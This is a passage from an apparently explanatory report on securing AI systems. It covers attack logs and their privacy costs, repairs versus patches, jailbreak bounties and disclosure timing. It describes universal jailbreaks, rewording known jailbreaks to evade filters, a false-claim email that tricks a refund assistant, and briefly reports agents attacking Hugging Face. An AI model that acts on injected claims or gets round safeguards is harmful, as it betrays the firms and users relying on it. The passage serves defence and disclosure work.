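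Someone also has to check the logs in time. Gleave thinks people underrate the fact that Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, because OpenAI had no internal monitoring that caught it.

Logs that help detect attacks also collect private information. The refund assistant's log would contain bank details, names and whatever else suppliers put in their emails, and a thief or a curious employee could read it. The Frontier Model Forum regards stored logs as an inexpensive way to find attacks that filters missed, but acknowledges that users may not want companies to keep their conversations.

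The firm could reduce the conflict by keeping tool requests and decisions for a year, deleting the full text of emails after 30 days unless someone has flagged them, and letting only a few people open flagged ones. If it discovered an attack after six months, it would still have a record of what the assistant did, but not the text of the email that caused it, unless someone had flagged that email.

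### Why repairs differ from patches

A patch for ordinary software can remove a flaw for good. Once the refund tool checks whether a charge has already been refunded, no email can trigger a second refund, however it is worded. Such repairs can take months. Microsoft took about four to fix EchoLeak, and Cursor took about five to fix the flaw in its command list.

The firm can change the assistant's instructions within minutes, but the earlier warning about approvals also blocked legitimate claims, and a supplier could get past it with a different excuse.

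Updating a filter is also faster than retraining the model, and how long the update stays effective depends on how much it covers. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. The underlying methods still produced hundreds of working attacks on two models. Anthropic's exchange classifier targeted a method instead of particular wordings, and the rate of high-risk flaws fell by about half. That repair was useful but partial, whereas a software patch is expected to close a flaw completely.

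Retraining takes longest, and its benefits may stay within one field. In the expert's set, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The results don't show whether retraining or new filters caused the drop in biology. Gleave thinks that developers simply started with biology, and that safeguards take about a year of work to get ready for production.

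A firm can also accidentally undo its provider's repairs by fine-tuning the model. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to remove a model's safety training. A firm that fine-tunes the refund assistant's model on past claims should therefore repeat its security tests afterwards, even if the claims look harmless.

If the log shows that a false claim has worked, the quickest reliable repair is to take away the system's permission to act on claims of that kind. The firm can send them all to a clerk the same afternoon, which stops the attack however it is worded but makes more work for staff. It can then look for a check that ordinary code can perform, and use a filter or new instructions for whatever the code can't decide. Whichever repair it uses, the firm also adds the successful email to its release tests.

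### Reporting flaws

Outsiders find many flaws first, so a firm needs to give them a reason and a place to report what they find. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty for its first constitutional classifiers found one universal jailbreak, which the company could study before criminals used it.

Bounty rules are harder to write for a model than for ordinary software. A researcher who reads another customer's data has clearly found a flaw, but a model that gives part of a dangerous procedure may have revealed no more than a textbook does. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic disputed a claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs didn't come from the model and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content. Outsiders can't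 check that finding because only Anthropic has the logs.

Developers also disagree about how serious jailbreaks are. Gleave says FAR.AI has reported similar universal jailbreaks to two companies, and one treated the finding as top priority while the other said it was "not on our roadmap". Anthropic has published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would help more if other companies used it too.

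The firm can avoid most of these arguments for the refund assistant. It can give researchers a copy of the assistant with invented accounts and pay for any email that produces a refund the accounts don't justify, provided the email works in, say, three of ten attempts.

Vulnerability identifiers suit the software around a model. EchoLeak and Cursor's flaw both have CVE numbers, because each had an owner, a definite fault and a fix. Jailbreaks are harder to record this way, because one may work on several companies' models, succeed one time in five, and stop working after an unannounced update. A useful record of a jailbreak would have to include the date, the model and its settings, the surrounding filters, the number of attempts and successes, and how the tester judged them. The jailbreak would also need to be tested again after each repair, since the repair may only have lowered its success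 rate.

Developers can use shared databases to learn which attacks to test for. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attack on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm. Developers can't use either to estimate how common attacks are, because firms rarely publish incidents that embarrass them and may not notice data theft at all.

Timing is the hardest part of disclosure. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually wait for a patch before publishing the details, often with a limit of about 90 days. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so there is no obvious date when publication becomes safe, and an attack on one model may work on others whose developers haven't been told about it. Timm and colleagues sent the full report to the developers before publishing, left the working details out of the public version, and offer the full one on request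 to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. It isn't clear that this list includes small companies that build on these models. They would learn that their model is weak, but might not get the attacks they need to test their own products.
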